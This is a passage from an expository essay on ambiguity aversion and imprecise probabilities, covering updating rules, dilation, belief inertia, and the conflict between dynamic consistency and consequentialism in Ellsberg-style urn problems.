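Nakamura and Yanagita exclude this with a weak form of transitivity: if a sure x is at least as good as f, and f is at least as good as a sure y, then x is at least as good as y. They show that the agent meets this condition exactly when every two experts have a prior in common. They also describe her using a second test, which f passes against g if every expert has at least one prior that favours f or is neutral. Weak transitivity corresponds to requiring f to pass both tests, and completeness to requiring it to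 pass at least one. An agent who satisfies both axioms considers f at least as good as g if the average of the two tests' figures is not negative. In the example, the bet on black fails the second test against a sure 0.4, and a sure 0.25 fails it against the bet. An agent who requires both tests leaves the bet unranked against each amount.

These agents all obey independence, so none of them can strictly prefer both red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". They may still choose that way if they find the bets in each pair equally good or can't compare them, but their preferences don't make that pattern more likely than its opposite.

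## How does such an agent learn?

When a Bayesian learns that an event has happened, she gives probability 0 to every state outside it and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1. This is called conditioning. An agent with a set of priors can condition each of them. But the event may also give her a reason to trust some priors less than others, so she has to decide whether to drop the ones that gave it a low probability.

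### Updating on "not yellow"

Suppose someone draws a ball from the urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, and tells the agent only that it isn't yellow. If the urn has n black balls, the drawn ball is one of 30 + n, so the probability of red is now 30/(30 + n).

Under full Bayesian updating, she conditions every prior. If she started with every mix from 0 to 60 black balls, the probability of red now ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black from 0 to 2/3. By the maxmin rule, the bet on red is worth 1/3 and the bet on black is worth 0, so she prefers red.

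Under maximum likelihood updating, she keeps only the priors that gave the news the highest probability, and updates those priors by conditioning on it. "Not yellow" was certain if the urn had 60 black balls and less than certain otherwise, so she acts as if it had 60. This gives red a probability of 1/3 and black a probability of 2/3, so she prefers black.

*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2015) studies a compromise between the two. The agent divides the probability each prior gave the news by the highest probability any prior gave it, and keeps the priors for which this ratio is at least a threshold ρ. A threshold of 0 gives full updating, and 1 gives maximum likelihood. For "not yellow", the ratio is (30 + n)/90.

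| Rule | Black balls in the mixes she keeps | Probability of red | Probability of black | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 to 60 | 1/3 to 1 | 0 to 2/3 | Red |
| Partial, ρ = 1/2 | 15 to 60 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 2/3 | Indifferent |
| Partial, ρ = 2/3 | 30 to 60 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 2/3 | Black |
| Maximum likelihood | 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Black |

Once yellow is ruled out, a Bayesian who thought the three colours equally likely would give red and black probability 1/2 each. The maxmin agent originally preferred betting on red to betting on black, and on "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Both choices are now between red and black, so any strict preference she has conflicts with one of her earlier ones.

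### How much should one observation count?

Kovach's main example is Kate, who is saving for retirement and consults three forecasters. She then learns that unemployment has risen, which rules out economic growth. The forecasters had given this news probabilities of 5/12, 10/12 and 11/12. With full updating, Kate still takes all three equally seriously, although one thought the news unlikely. With maximum likelihood, she listens only to the forecaster who said 11/12, although the one who said 10/12 did almost as well. Any threshold above 5/11 and up to 10/11 drops only the worst forecast.

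Maximum likelihood can also make the order of the evidence matter too much. Suppose the agent starts with mixes of 20 to 40 black balls. She draws a black ball, puts it back, and then draws a yellow one. If she considers both draws together, the mix that makes them most likely has 30 black balls. But if she updates after each draw, she keeps only the mix of 40 after the black ball, and the yellow ball cannot bring back the mixes she dropped. If she had drawn yellow first, she would have kept only the mix of 20. Kovach shows that partial updating can have the same fault, and that only full updating is sure to avoid it.

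Full updating also keeps the agent's valuations before and after the news consistent, by a condition that the economist Cesaltina Pires used to characterise the rule in 2002. Suppose that, after learning "not yellow", an agent finds a bet exactly as good as a sure utility x. Then, before the news, she should find x exactly as good as an act that gives her the bet if the ball isn't yellow and x if it is. Maximum likelihood updating violates this condition. An agent who uses it values the bet on black at 2/3 after the news. Before the news, she values an act that pays a utility of 1 on black, 0 on red and 2/3 on yellow at only 4/9, because there may be no black balls.

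The threshold in partial updating can differ between events. An agent might set it lower when she distrusts the source of the news. Letting it vary is reasonable, but it makes the rule hard to test with a single choice, because after "not yellow", a preference for red, a preference for black and indifference are all consistent with some threshold.

The three rules also differ in how cautious they make the agent. Dropping priors can only raise the lowest expected utility of a bet, so full updating leaves her the most averse to ambiguity and maximum likelihood the least. But partial updating can rank two bets differently from both of the other rules. In another of Kovach's examples, full updating and maximum likelihood both make Kate indifferent between two bets, while partial updating with a threshold of 1/2 makes her strictly prefer one.

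### A fair coin with painted sides

An observation can widen the agent's range of probabilities for an event, whatever the result. It dilates the event's probability if, for every possible result, the new range contains the old one and is wider. In *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) investigated when this happens.

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Roger White. Topey's *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* retells it with Mark, who has no idea whether some proposition X is true, and Jack, who knows. Jack paints over both sides of a fair coin so that Mark can't tell heads from tails. He writes "X" on one side and "not X" on the other, and tells Mark that the true statement is on the heads side. Then he tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up. Mark now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true.

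Take one of Mark's priors, and let x be the probability it gives to X. The coin lands with "X" up if X is true and the coin lands heads, or if X is false and it lands tails. The probability of this is

(x × 1/2) + ((1 − x) × 1/2) = 1/2.

The probability that X is true and the coin lands heads is x/2. After Mark sees "X", the probability of heads is therefore

(x/2) / (1/2) = x.

If Mark's priors give X every probability from 0 to 1, his probability for heads has gone from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. If "not X" had landed up, a prior that gives X probability x would have given heads probability 1 − x, which also covers the whole range. Maximum likelihood and partial updating don't help, because every prior gave each result a probability of 1/2, so Mark has no reason to drop any of them.

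White thinks this is absurd. Mark knows that the coin is fair and knows nothing about X, so seeing "X" shouldn't change his view of the coin. White also appeals to the Reflection Principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Roughly, the principle is that if you know what your degree of belief will be after you learn more, you should have that degree of belief now. Mark knows before the toss that he will end up with the range from 0 to 1 for heads, so by the principle he should have that range already, which is silly for a coin he knows to be fair. White concludes that Mark's belief about X can't rationally be imprecise.

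The complaint about irrelevance is the weaker of the two. If Mark were 90 per cent sure of X, seeing "X" should make him 90 per cent sure of heads. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the result is irrelevant to heads only for someone who gives X a probability of exactly 1/2. Mark's set of priors behaves like a group of people who all agree that the coin is fair but have different views about X. After the toss they will disagree about heads, although each of them has updated correctly.

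James Joyce answered the argument from the Reflection Principle by denying that Mark ends up with the same belief whichever side lands up. The priors that made X likely make heads likely if "X" is up and unlikely if "not X" is up. The range is the same in both cases, but the sets of priors are different.

This is easier to see if X is "the ball drawn from the urn is black", which has a probability between 0 and 2/3. Seeing "black" on the coin changes the range for heads to 0 to 2/3, and seeing "not black" changes it to 1/3 to 1. Both ranges are wider than the original 1/2, but they differ from each other. In White's example, both ranges happen to run from 0 to 1, which hides the difference.

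Topey replies that differences of this kind usually don't matter. Suppose Mark knows that tomorrow he will learn either that Amanda came to his party if and only if Becky did, or that Amanda came if and only if Carl did. If he will be equally confident in either case that Amanda came, he should be that confident today, even though the news would link her to different friends. Topey also argues that Joyce's view implies that Mark has different attitudes towards X and "not X" before the toss, although no evidence favours either.

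Joyce's reply is still better. The Reflection Principle holds for a Bayesian because her current probability is the average of the probabilities she may have later, so if these are all the same number, she must have that number now. Each of Mark's priors satisfies the principle, since a prior that gives X a probability of x will later give heads either x or 1 − x, with equal chances, and these average to 1/2. The principle fails only when applied to the range as a whole, and the averaging argument gives no reason to apply it that way.

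The difference between Mark's two possible beliefs also affects how he should bet. After seeing "X", if he bets on both heads and "not X", he can be certain that exactly one bet will win. After seeing "not X", the same two bets either both win or both lose. His attitudes towards X and "not X" do differ in one sense, since every prior that makes one likely makes the other unlikely, but this doesn't favour either.

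Dilation can make an agent prefer to avoid information, though. Suppose Mark follows the maxmin rule and can choose between a sure utility of 0.4 and a bet that pays a utility of 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Before he looks at the coin, he values the bet at 0.5 and takes it. After he looks, he values the bet at 0 whichever side is up, and takes the 0.4. He would therefore rather choose without looking. A Bayesian who gives X a probability of 0.8 would want to look, because she could then take the bet if she saw "X" and the sure amount if she saw "not X". This would raise her average utility from 0.5 to 0.6.

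Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with a result by Ramsey and the statistician I. J. Good that free information is worth having before a decision. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that, in certain models that use sets of priors, dilation can appear in the limit as data accumulate as well as after a single observation.

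### Learning nothing from a thousand draws

An agent who keeps every prior may also fail to learn from evidence that seems overwhelming. In the earlier sample of 100 draws with replacement, 30 balls were black. Each of her priors corresponds to a particular mix. If the mix has n black balls, the chance of black is n/90 on every draw, whatever colours came before, so conditioning on the 100 draws leaves each prior's probability for the next draw unchanged. She can exclude only a mix with no black balls and, if she has drawn a yellow, one with no yellow balls. Her probabilities for black still range from 1/90 to 59/90, and more draws won't narrow that range.

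Partial updating solves this problem. If she records only whether each ball is black, the mix with 27 black balls makes her results most likely. With a threshold of 0.15, she keeps only mixes with 20 to 35 black balls, so her range for the probability of black becomes about 0.22 to 0.39. This is close to the 95 per cent confidence interval from the same sample.

She could instead use priors that give probabilities to the mixes, so that she can learn under each prior. But she may still not learn if the set of priors is too large. Suppose she knows that the urn has either 40 black balls or 20. Drawing a black ball is twice as likely with 40, so each black ball doubles the odds in favour of 40. Ten in a row multiply the odds by 1,024.

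| Probability of 40 black balls before | After ten black draws |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.506 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 1 |

If her set includes every probability from 0 to 1, it still includes them all after the ten draws. Removing only 0 and 1 makes no difference, because however many black balls she draws, some priors started close enough to 0 to stay near it. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and Levi discussed it in 1980.

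This didn't trouble Walley, who thought that someone who claims to know nothing should expect to conclude nothing, and that such extreme sets are of little practical use. But he added that sets close to complete ignorance can still lead to reasonable conclusions. If the agent's probabilities for 40 black balls start between 0.001 and 0.999, for example, they are all above one half after ten black draws and all about 0.999 or higher after twenty.

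### Limiting how slowly a prior can learn

Statisticians often face a version of this problem in which the unknown proportion can be any number from 0 to 1. Imagine a very large urn with only black and yellow balls. A common choice of prior for the share of black is a Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b. It gives black a probability of a/(a + b) on the first draw. After m draws, k of them black, the probability of black on the next draw is

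(a + k) / (a + b + m).

The agent learns as if she had already seen *a* black balls and *b* yellow ones. With *a* = *b* = 1, she starts with a probability of 1/2 that the next ball is black, and seeing 30 black balls in 100 draws lowers it to 31/102, or about 0.30. With *a* = 9,900 and *b* = 100, she starts at 0.99, and the same draws lower it only to 0.98.

If her set contains every Beta prior, her range for the next draw is everything between 0 and 1, however many draws she has seen. This is compatible with a well-known defence of Bayesian methods, that under a few conditions people with different priors come to agree as the evidence accumulates. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, describe this "washing out" of priors as a pillar of Bayesian philosophy. The prediction from any given Beta prior will get close to the true share after enough draws. But the number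 of draws needed grows with a + b, and the set contains priors with a + b as large as you like, so no number of draws is enough for all of them.

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model (1996) avoids this by fixing the sum a + b at some number s. For an urn with two colours, the agent keeps every Beta prior with that sum. After m draws, k of them black, her probability for black can take any value strictly between k/(m + s) and (k + s)/(m + s). The table compares the two sets of priors when 30 per cent of the draws are black.

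| Draws | Black | Range with every Beta prior | Range with s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.42 |
| 100 | 30 | 0 to 1 | 0.294 to 0.314 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0 to 1 | 0.299 to 0.301 |

Before the first draw, the agent with s = 2 is as noncommittal about the colour of the next ball as the agent with every Beta prior. She can still learn because she has limited how much evidence it takes to move any of her priors. After m draws, the width of her range is s/(m + s), which depends only on the number of draws. Unlike in White's example, the width measures how much evidence she has.

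The remaining difficulty is choosing s. With s = 20, the range after ten draws is 0.10 to 0.77 instead of 0.25 to 0.42. She can't learn from the draws which value to use, since s determines how much the draws should count.

Some philosophers treat belief inertia as an objection to the idea that an agent should keep every prior her evidence allows. When she has no evidence, this idea seems to require a set of priors from which she can't learn. Susanna Rinard concludes that a range from 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief. Walley's model also has a range from 0 to 1 for the first draw but still lets the agent learn. This suggests the narrower conclusion that she can be completely undecided about the next ball only if she isn't also completely undecided about how much to learn from a sample.

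## Why do ambiguity-averse agents abandon their own plans?

An agent who expects to learn something before she chooses can plan how she will respond, but once she learns it, she may no longer want to follow her plan. This doesn't happen to a Bayesian whose tastes stay the same, but it does happen to people with Ellsberg's preferences. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, consider these changes of plan good evidence that those preferences are irrational.

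### A plan for the urn

Someone draws a ball from the urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. If the ball is yellow, the agent receives a fixed payment and the game ends. Otherwise, she learns only that it isn't yellow, then bets on red or black to win $100. Before the draw, each of her plans amounts to one of Ellsberg's four bets.

| Payment on yellow | Plan to bet on red | Plan to bet on black | Plan she prefers |
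|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Wins on red | Wins on black | Red |
| $100 | Wins on red or yellow | Wins on black or yellow | Black |

Now suppose she learns that the ball isn't yellow. She knows the same thing about the ball and can make the same two bets, whatever yellow would have paid. If she bets on red in both cases, she abandons her plan for the case where yellow pays $100. If she bets on black in both cases, she abandons her plan for the case where yellow pays nothing. She can keep to both plans only by letting her choice depend on a payment she can no longer receive.

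She therefore has to give up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism. Dynamic consistency means she later wants to carry out the plan she judged best at the start. Consequentialism in decision trees means her choice depends only on what can still happen, and is unrelated to the ethical theory of the same name.

No updating rule avoids this, because the argument doesn't depend on her probabilities after the news. If she initially allows for every mix from 0 to 60 black balls, full Bayesian updating makes her bet on red and maximum likelihood updating makes her bet on black, so each rule breaks one of the plans. A rule that leaves her indifferent would let her follow either plan, but she would abandon her plan if the other bet paid an extra cent. The cent wouldn't change the plan itself, because she preferred it by far more than that, but it would decide her choice once she was indifferent.

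The argument assumes that she values a plan exactly as she values the bet it amounts to, an assumption economists call reduction. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Siniscalchi accepts reduction for the sake of the debate but points out that it is a substantive assumption about preferences. Someone who cares about how she receives information, as well as what she ends up with, may not satisfy it.

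### What the general results assume

The same conflict arises for anyone who violates the sure-thing principle. Suppose the agent will learn whether an event E has happened and will get h if it hasn't.

1. By dynamic consistency, she prefers f to g after learning E exactly when she preferred "f on E, h elsewhere" to "g on E, h elsewhere" before.
2. By consequentialism, her preference after learning E does not depend on h.
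3. Her preference before learning E therefore cannot depend on h either, which is the sure-thing principle.

The converse holds too. If her ranking obeys the sure-thing principle, she can use the first line to define her later preferences, and they will have both properties. For someone who maximises expected utility, these later preferences come from ordinary conditioning. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, cite a 2002 paper by Paolo Ghirardato as the classic reference for this link between conditioning and dynamic consistency. The link applies when the agent learns which of several non-overlapping events has happened, such as "yellow" or "not yellow".

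In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond reached a broader conclusion from assumptions about behaviour alone. He considered every finite decision tree, with known or unknown odds, and assumed that a person acts in the later part of a tree as she would if that part were the whole problem. He also made what he called a "consequentialist" assumption, that the results she may bring about depend only on which results the tree makes available, not on its shape. She must then have a complete and transitive ranking that obeys independence and a form of the sure-thing principle. If her behaviour is also continuous, she maximises expected utility, and under a few more conditions she has subjective probabilities that she updates by conditioning.

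Hammond's result is only as convincing as his assumptions, and an ambiguity-averse agent rejects them in the urn tree. If she must bet before learning anything about the ball, she bets on black when yellow pays $100. If she hears "not yellow" first and treats what is left as a new problem, she may bet on red. The same bets are available in both trees, so any change in her choice comes from the shape of the tree.

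In "Dynamically consistent beliefs must be Bayesian" (1993), Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton assumed that an agent is dynamically consistent and meets most of Savage's other conditions. They also assumed that her choice of which event to stake a prize on, before or after any news, does not depend on the size of the prize. They showed that she must then rank events by a single probability and update it by conditioning. They did not assume full consequentialism, so payments on closed branches could still affect her choices. She need not maximise expected utility, so the result allows Allais's choices but not Ellsberg's.

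Ellsberg's preferences violate the last assumption. Suppose yellow always pays $50, and an agent who learns that the ball is not yellow can then bet on red or black. If a winning bet pays $100 and a losing bet pays $50, yellow pays the same as losing, so she plans to bet on red. If a winning bet pays $50 and a losing bet pays nothing, yellow pays the same as winning, so she plans to bet on black. An agent who carries out both plans seems to think red is more likely than black at one set of stakes and less likely at the other.

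### Do closed branches still matter?

In 1989 Mark Machina argued that people whose preferences violate independence can keep their plans if they give up consequentialism. In a passage that Al-Najjar and Weinstein quote, he describes the consequentialist as "snipping" the decision tree just before the current choice and throwing the rest away. This is harmless under expected utility, because each outcome adds to the total separately. But if the value of one outcome depends on what else might have happened, the discarded branches were part of what made the plan good.

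In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then reminds his mother that she prefers a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks for another. If she ignored the past, she would have to agree, and would have to do so again after every toss. A sensible mother would refuse because Benjamin has already had his chance.

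The example is a good reason to think that history can matter, but it is less clear that it helps the agent with the urn. The mother can treat "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because I chose her" as different outcomes, so she can maximise expected utility and still refuse a second toss. An agent who wins $100 on black, however, has the same $100 whatever yellow would have paid.

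She could reply that she planned to bet on black because, with a prize on yellow, it gave her a known two-thirds chance of winning, and that she is only finishing what she started. Al-Najjar and Weinstein answer that yellow stopped being a useful hedge when she learned that the ball wasn't yellow. This seems right about her present odds, which are the same in both trees. Machina's defender has to say that a risk already taken can be a reason for a choice even when it doesn't affect those odds. That view is coherent, but the example of the mother and her treat may not be enough to persuade people who don't already share it.

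### Money already spent

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's sunk-cost example is meant to show how strange it is to keep both plans. Before the draw, the agent can pay a nonrefundable price to receive $10 instead of nothing if the ball is yellow. If it isn't yellow, she bets on red or black to win $10, whether or not she paid. The table shows her net payoffs when the price is $3, and the value of each plan under the maxmin rule if she considers every mix and her utility is proportional to money.

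| Plan | Red | Black | Yellow | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't pay, bet on red | $10 | $0 | $0 | $3.33 |
| Don't pay, bet on black | $0 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay $3, bet on red | $7 | −$3 | $7 | $0.33 |
| Pay $3, bet on black | −$3 | $7 | $7 | $3.67 |

At a price of $3, her best plan is to pay and then bet on black. At $4, that plan would be worth only $2.67, so she would keep her money and plan to bet on red. The switch comes at $3.33. After "not yellow", she faces the same two bets whether or not she paid, except that every payoff is $3 lower if she did. If she carries out her plans, she bets on black if she paid and on red if she didn't. Economics students learn to ignore costs they can't recover, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein think anyone who finds herself choosing this way should be embarrassed.

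Siniscalchi objects that the price has no direct effect on her later choice. Even if it were zero, she would bet on black in the branch where yellow had a prize and on red in the branch where it didn't. He is right about the maxmin rule, under which subtracting the same amount from every payoff never changes her ranking. If she had lost $3 on the way to the urn and yellow still paid nothing extra, she would bet on red as before. The example is therefore another case of a closed branch affecting a choice, and describing it in terms of sunk costs makes it sound worse than it is.

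With some other rules, the complaint applies literally. Under the smooth rule with a square-root φ, for example, an agent who thinks the urn has either 0 or 60 black balls, with equal chances, values the bet on black at about 0.17, so she prefers a sure utility of 0.2. If 1 is added to every outcome, she values the bet at about 1.31 and prefers it to a sure 1.2. An unavoidable loss of 1 from every outcome would then reverse her preference again.

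Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, replies that many key arguments against ambiguity aversion do not apply to quite a few newer models. Recursive models, for example, in which the agent values a decision tree by working back from the last choice, can avoid the sunk-cost result. With full updating, the agent bets on red after "not yellow" whether or not she has paid, and she knows this when she decides whether to pay.

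But she no longer values a plan only by the bet it amounts to. If she learns the colour all at once, a bet on "black or yellow" is worth two-thirds of the prize to her. If she first learns whether the ball is yellow, the same bet is worth nothing, because she assumes the worst at each stage separately, first that the ball won't be yellow and then that it won't be black. In this tree she no longer prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". So although Mukerji's reply is correct about such models, it doesn't show how to keep both of Ellsberg's preferences in every tree.

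### Paying not to see a coin

If the agent instead keeps consequentialism and knows that she will depart from her plan, she may want to avoid information that would give her the opportunity to do so. In the dilation example, for instance, looking at a painted coin made Mark worse off by his own standard. A simpler case needs no updating about the uncertain event.

Suppose a bet on either side of the earlier coin, whose chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, costs 50 cents and pays $1.10. A maxmin agent refuses each bet on its own because at worst she expects to lose 6 cents.

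Now let a fair coin decide which bet she gets. She must accept or refuse before she sees how the fair coin lands. If the uncertain coin has a chance p of landing heads, her expected result is

½ × ($1.10p − $0.50) + ½ × ($1.10(1 − p) − $0.50) = $0.05,

whatever p is, so she accepts. But if she sees the fair coin first, she knows which bet she has, its worst expected result is −6 cents, and she refuses. Looking leaves her with nothing instead of an expected gain of 5 cents. She would pay anything up to 5 cents not to see a coin that tells her nothing about the uncertain one.

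A Bayesian has no reason to pay to avoid looking. If she thinks each side of the uncertain coin is equally likely, she accepts both bets and doesn't care whether she looks. If she thinks the probability of heads is 0.42, the bet on tails is worth about 14 cents to her and the bet on heads about −4 cents, so she would rather look and refuse the bet on heads.

The agent's wish not to look depends on when she takes account of the fair coin. The 5 cents comes from averaging the two bets for each value of p and then finding the worst case. She could instead find the worst case of each bet and then average:

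(½ × −$0.06) + (½ × −$0.06) = −$0.06.

By this calculation, she refuses both before and after the toss, and has no reason to avoid seeing the result. One might defend the calculation because she will only ever hold one of the two bets, so neither can offset a loss on the other.

But this brings back Raiffa's objection. If the agent finds the worst case of each bet before averaging, she values his coin toss between red and "black or yellow" at 1/2, but his toss between black and "red or yellow" at only 1/6, although both give an even chance of $100. She would pay to exchange one even chance for another. To avoid that, she has to treat the coin as a hedge until it lands, which gives her a reason to avoid seeing the result.

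### Information or commitment?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein show the same aversion with the urn. Suppose yellow pays $100 whichever color the agent bets on, and she can either bet at once or wait to hear whether the ball is yellow. If she bets at once, she bets on black and wins on 60 balls. If she waits and uses full Bayesian updating, she will bet on red after hearing "not yellow". Waiting therefore gives her a bet on "red or yellow", which she values as only a 1/3 chance of winning, so she prefers not to wait. With maximum likelihood updating she would be happy to wait, but she would avoid the news if yellow paid nothing, because she would plan to bet on red and then switch to black after hearing "not yellow".

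Critics find it especially odd that a theory about people who lack information allows them to prefer not to get more. In their view, a statistician should be embarrassed to avoid looking at her data, and people who worry about unknown odds should want evidence more than others do.

Siniscalchi answers that the agent doesn't dislike the news. Betting at once keeps the news from her, but it also commits her to black. If she were already committed to black, she would be indifferent to hearing the news, so she must value the commitment. He compares her to a person who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a sure 2. That choice doesn't show that the person likes risk, because the gamble also pays more on average.

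He adds that the urn example is a poor test because the news in it is useless even to someone who can commit. In his modified version, an agent who doesn't wait can bet only on "red or yellow", worth 1/3, or on black, worth 0. If she waits, she can take the prize if the ball is yellow and bet on either red or black if it isn't. If she could commit to betting on black after "not yellow", she would in effect be betting on "black or yellow", worth 2/3, so the news would raise her value by 1/3. Without commitment, she will bet on red instead and end up with 1/3, the same as if she hadn't waited. In another of Siniscalchi's examples, the lack of commitment reduces the benefit of the news without removing it.

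This account of what the agent is doing is convincing, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein still object that she shouldn't need to commit. A smoker may sensibly throw away his cigarettes, because he can't argue himself out of a craving. The agent with the urn, they say, faces only her own way of thinking about uncertainty, which she is free to change. Siniscalchi replies that we should let her reconsider for as long as she likes before we study her choices. If she still prefers black before the news and red after it, he argues, those are her preferences, and critics who object to them are expressing their own preferences.

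The smoker comparison favours Al-Najjar and Weinstein in one respect. The smoker thinks his later self will be wrong. The agent with the urn has the same tastes throughout, and her later self knows everything her earlier self knew and more, so it is hard for her to say why the earlier plan should prevail. But this doesn't establish that she would change her mind after an explanation, and neither side had tested that. Siniscalchi suggests that experiments on how people behave in such trees might be more useful than further argument about what is reasonable.

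### Which property should go?

Siniscalchi's title refers to three things that a theorist might want:

- full generality in the attitudes to ambiguity that the theory allows
- consequentialism
- dynamic consistency

He argues that a theory can have any two of the three in full, or a little of each, but not all three in full. He gives up dynamic consistency and assumes that the agent foresees her later choices. He has doubts about giving up consequentialism instead, because an agent who keeps her plans that way may have to treat a bet as ambiguous in one decision tree but not in another, even though she has learned the same thing in both. He doesn't defend agents who fail to foresee their reversals, since they can end up with less in every state.

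Al-Najjar and Weinstein would give up the generality, which for them means giving up Ellsberg's preferences. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, observes that their argument can be reversed. If ambiguity aversion is rational, planning under ambiguity may really be difficult, and we may have to get used to it. But he agrees that the usual models don't explain why Ellsberg's choices are a rational response to poor information.

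Nehring prefers to start from Bewley's unanimity rule, which avoids the reversals. Under that rule, the agent with the widest set of priors can't rank red against black before the news or after it, so she has no strict preference to reverse. She still has to choose, and Nehring thinks she should look for a choice that is robust, meaning one that she can endorse without relying on an arbitrary probability. What is robust can depend on the other options. He illustrates this with a version of Pascal's wager:

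| Way of life | This faith's god exists | Another god exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Religious, in this faith | 9 | −11 | −1 |

If there is only one faith, it is the better choice whenever its god has more than a 5 per cent chance of existing, which a person with little evidence might find reasonable. Suppose instead that there are 25 faiths and she has no reason to favour any of them. Picking one at random gives her an expected utility of −11 + 20/25 = −10.2 if one of the gods exists and −1 if none does, so a secular life is better either way. To justify any particular faith, she would have to give its god a probability above 5 per cent, and she can't do that for all 25. Nehring concludes that robust choice legitimately violates the usual requirement that a person's choice between two options should not depend on which other options are available.

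This is a good reason to doubt that every dependence on context is a mistake, but it is less useful to an agent who wants to keep both of her plans for the urn. Once she learns that the ball is not yellow, her menu contains the same two bets whatever yellow would have paid. A rule that depends only on her menu and what she knows about the ball therefore makes her choose the same way in both trees.

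In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) credit Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing weaknesses in the foundations of economics and game theory. They accept that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one. Answering those questions might give the health official a probability she could defend to the parents, but it would not remove the conflict in the urn tree for anyone who still had both of Ellsberg's preferences.

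## What can make their plans hold together?

An agent with Ellsberg's preferences cannot carry out both of her plans for the urn if she judges each later choice only by what can still happen. To deal with this, she can use a set of priors for which the conflict never arises, let her earlier plan influence her later choice, or accept that she will change her mind and plan around it.

### Rectangular sets of priors

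A Bayesian's plans hold together because her probability of red is the probability that the ball isn't yellow times the probability that it's red if it isn't yellow. After hearing "not yellow", she uses the same conditional probability that she used to make her plan. A maxmin agent may use a different one, because the prior that is worst for the plan as a whole can differ from the prior that is worst after she hears the news.

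Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, identified the sets of priors that avoid this. A set is rectangular if any belief in it about what the agent will learn can be combined with any conditional beliefs in it about what follows. If she will learn whether an event E has happened, then for any priors P₁, P₂ and P₃ in the set, the set must also contain the prior Q, where

Q(A) = P₁(E) × P₂(A given E) + P₁(not E) × P₃(A given not E)

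for every event A. They proved that an agent who follows the maxmin rule at every point in a decision tree is dynamically consistent exactly when her set is rectangular and she conditions every prior in it. (They also assume that every prior gives every possible event some probability. This excludes urns with no black or no yellow balls, but the figures below would hardly change without them.)

The set of all mixes for the urn with 30 red balls is not rectangular. If the urn has no black balls, the chance of "not yellow" is 1/3, and red is certain given "not yellow". If it has 60 black balls, "not yellow" is certain, and the chance of red given "not yellow" is 1/3. A rectangular set must also allow the two 1/3 chances together, which gives red a probability of 1/9, and the two certainties together, which gives red a probability of 1. The table shows what happens when the agent enlarges her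 set just enough to make it rectangular.

| Bet | Value with the original set | Value with the enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

She now prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", so she plans to bet on red whatever yellow pays, and she still wants to after learning that the ball is not yellow. Her plans are consistent because she has lost one of Ellsberg's two preferences. If she starts with 20 to 40 black balls, the enlarged set makes the bets worth about 0.24 for red, 0.22 for black, 0.56 for "red or yellow" and 0.53 for "black or yellow". The same preference reverses, but by much less.

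A prior that makes red certain is odd for an agent who knows that two-thirds of the balls are not red. Epstein and Schneider answer that the set of priors describing her preferences differs from the set of probabilities she thinks possible, because it also reflects how she reasons backwards through the tree. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) describes the enlargement as adding experts to a panel until their opinions form a rectangular set. For the urn, one of the added experts would have to believe that every ball is red, and it is hard to see why an agent who knows otherwise would consult him.

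Epstein and Schneider conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in settings like the urn. They don't claim that the new ranking of the bets is correct.

### Should it matter what she will be told?

Whether a set is rectangular depends on what the agent will learn. If she will learn whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular, because every prior gives red a probability of 1/3 and the set allows every division of the remaining 2/3 between black and yellow. A bet on "black or yellow" is then worth 2/3 to her instead of 0, even if she has already placed it and cannot act on the news. She would pay to be told first whether the ball is red, although she will eventually learn its colour anyway.

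This seems unreasonable for an urn, but it is more natural when uncertainty arises one step at a time. In one of Epstein and Schneider's examples, a quantity rises or falls by one unit each period. Whatever has happened so far, the agent thinks the chance of a rise is between, say, 0.4 and 0.6. The resulting set of priors is rectangular because the chance can differ between periods. This is a sensible way to think about a price that responds to new events every day.

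A rectangular set is less sensible for a single bent coin. If the coin's chance of heads is fixed somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, two tosses match with a probability of at least 1/2. But the rectangular set also includes a prior on which the chance of heads is 0.4 after a head and 0.6 after a tail, which lowers the minimum probability of a match to 0.4. An agent who uses this set would therefore prefer a known 45 per cent chance of a prize to winning it if the tosses match. She prefers this because the set allows the coin's bias to change after the first toss, even though she knows it doesn't.

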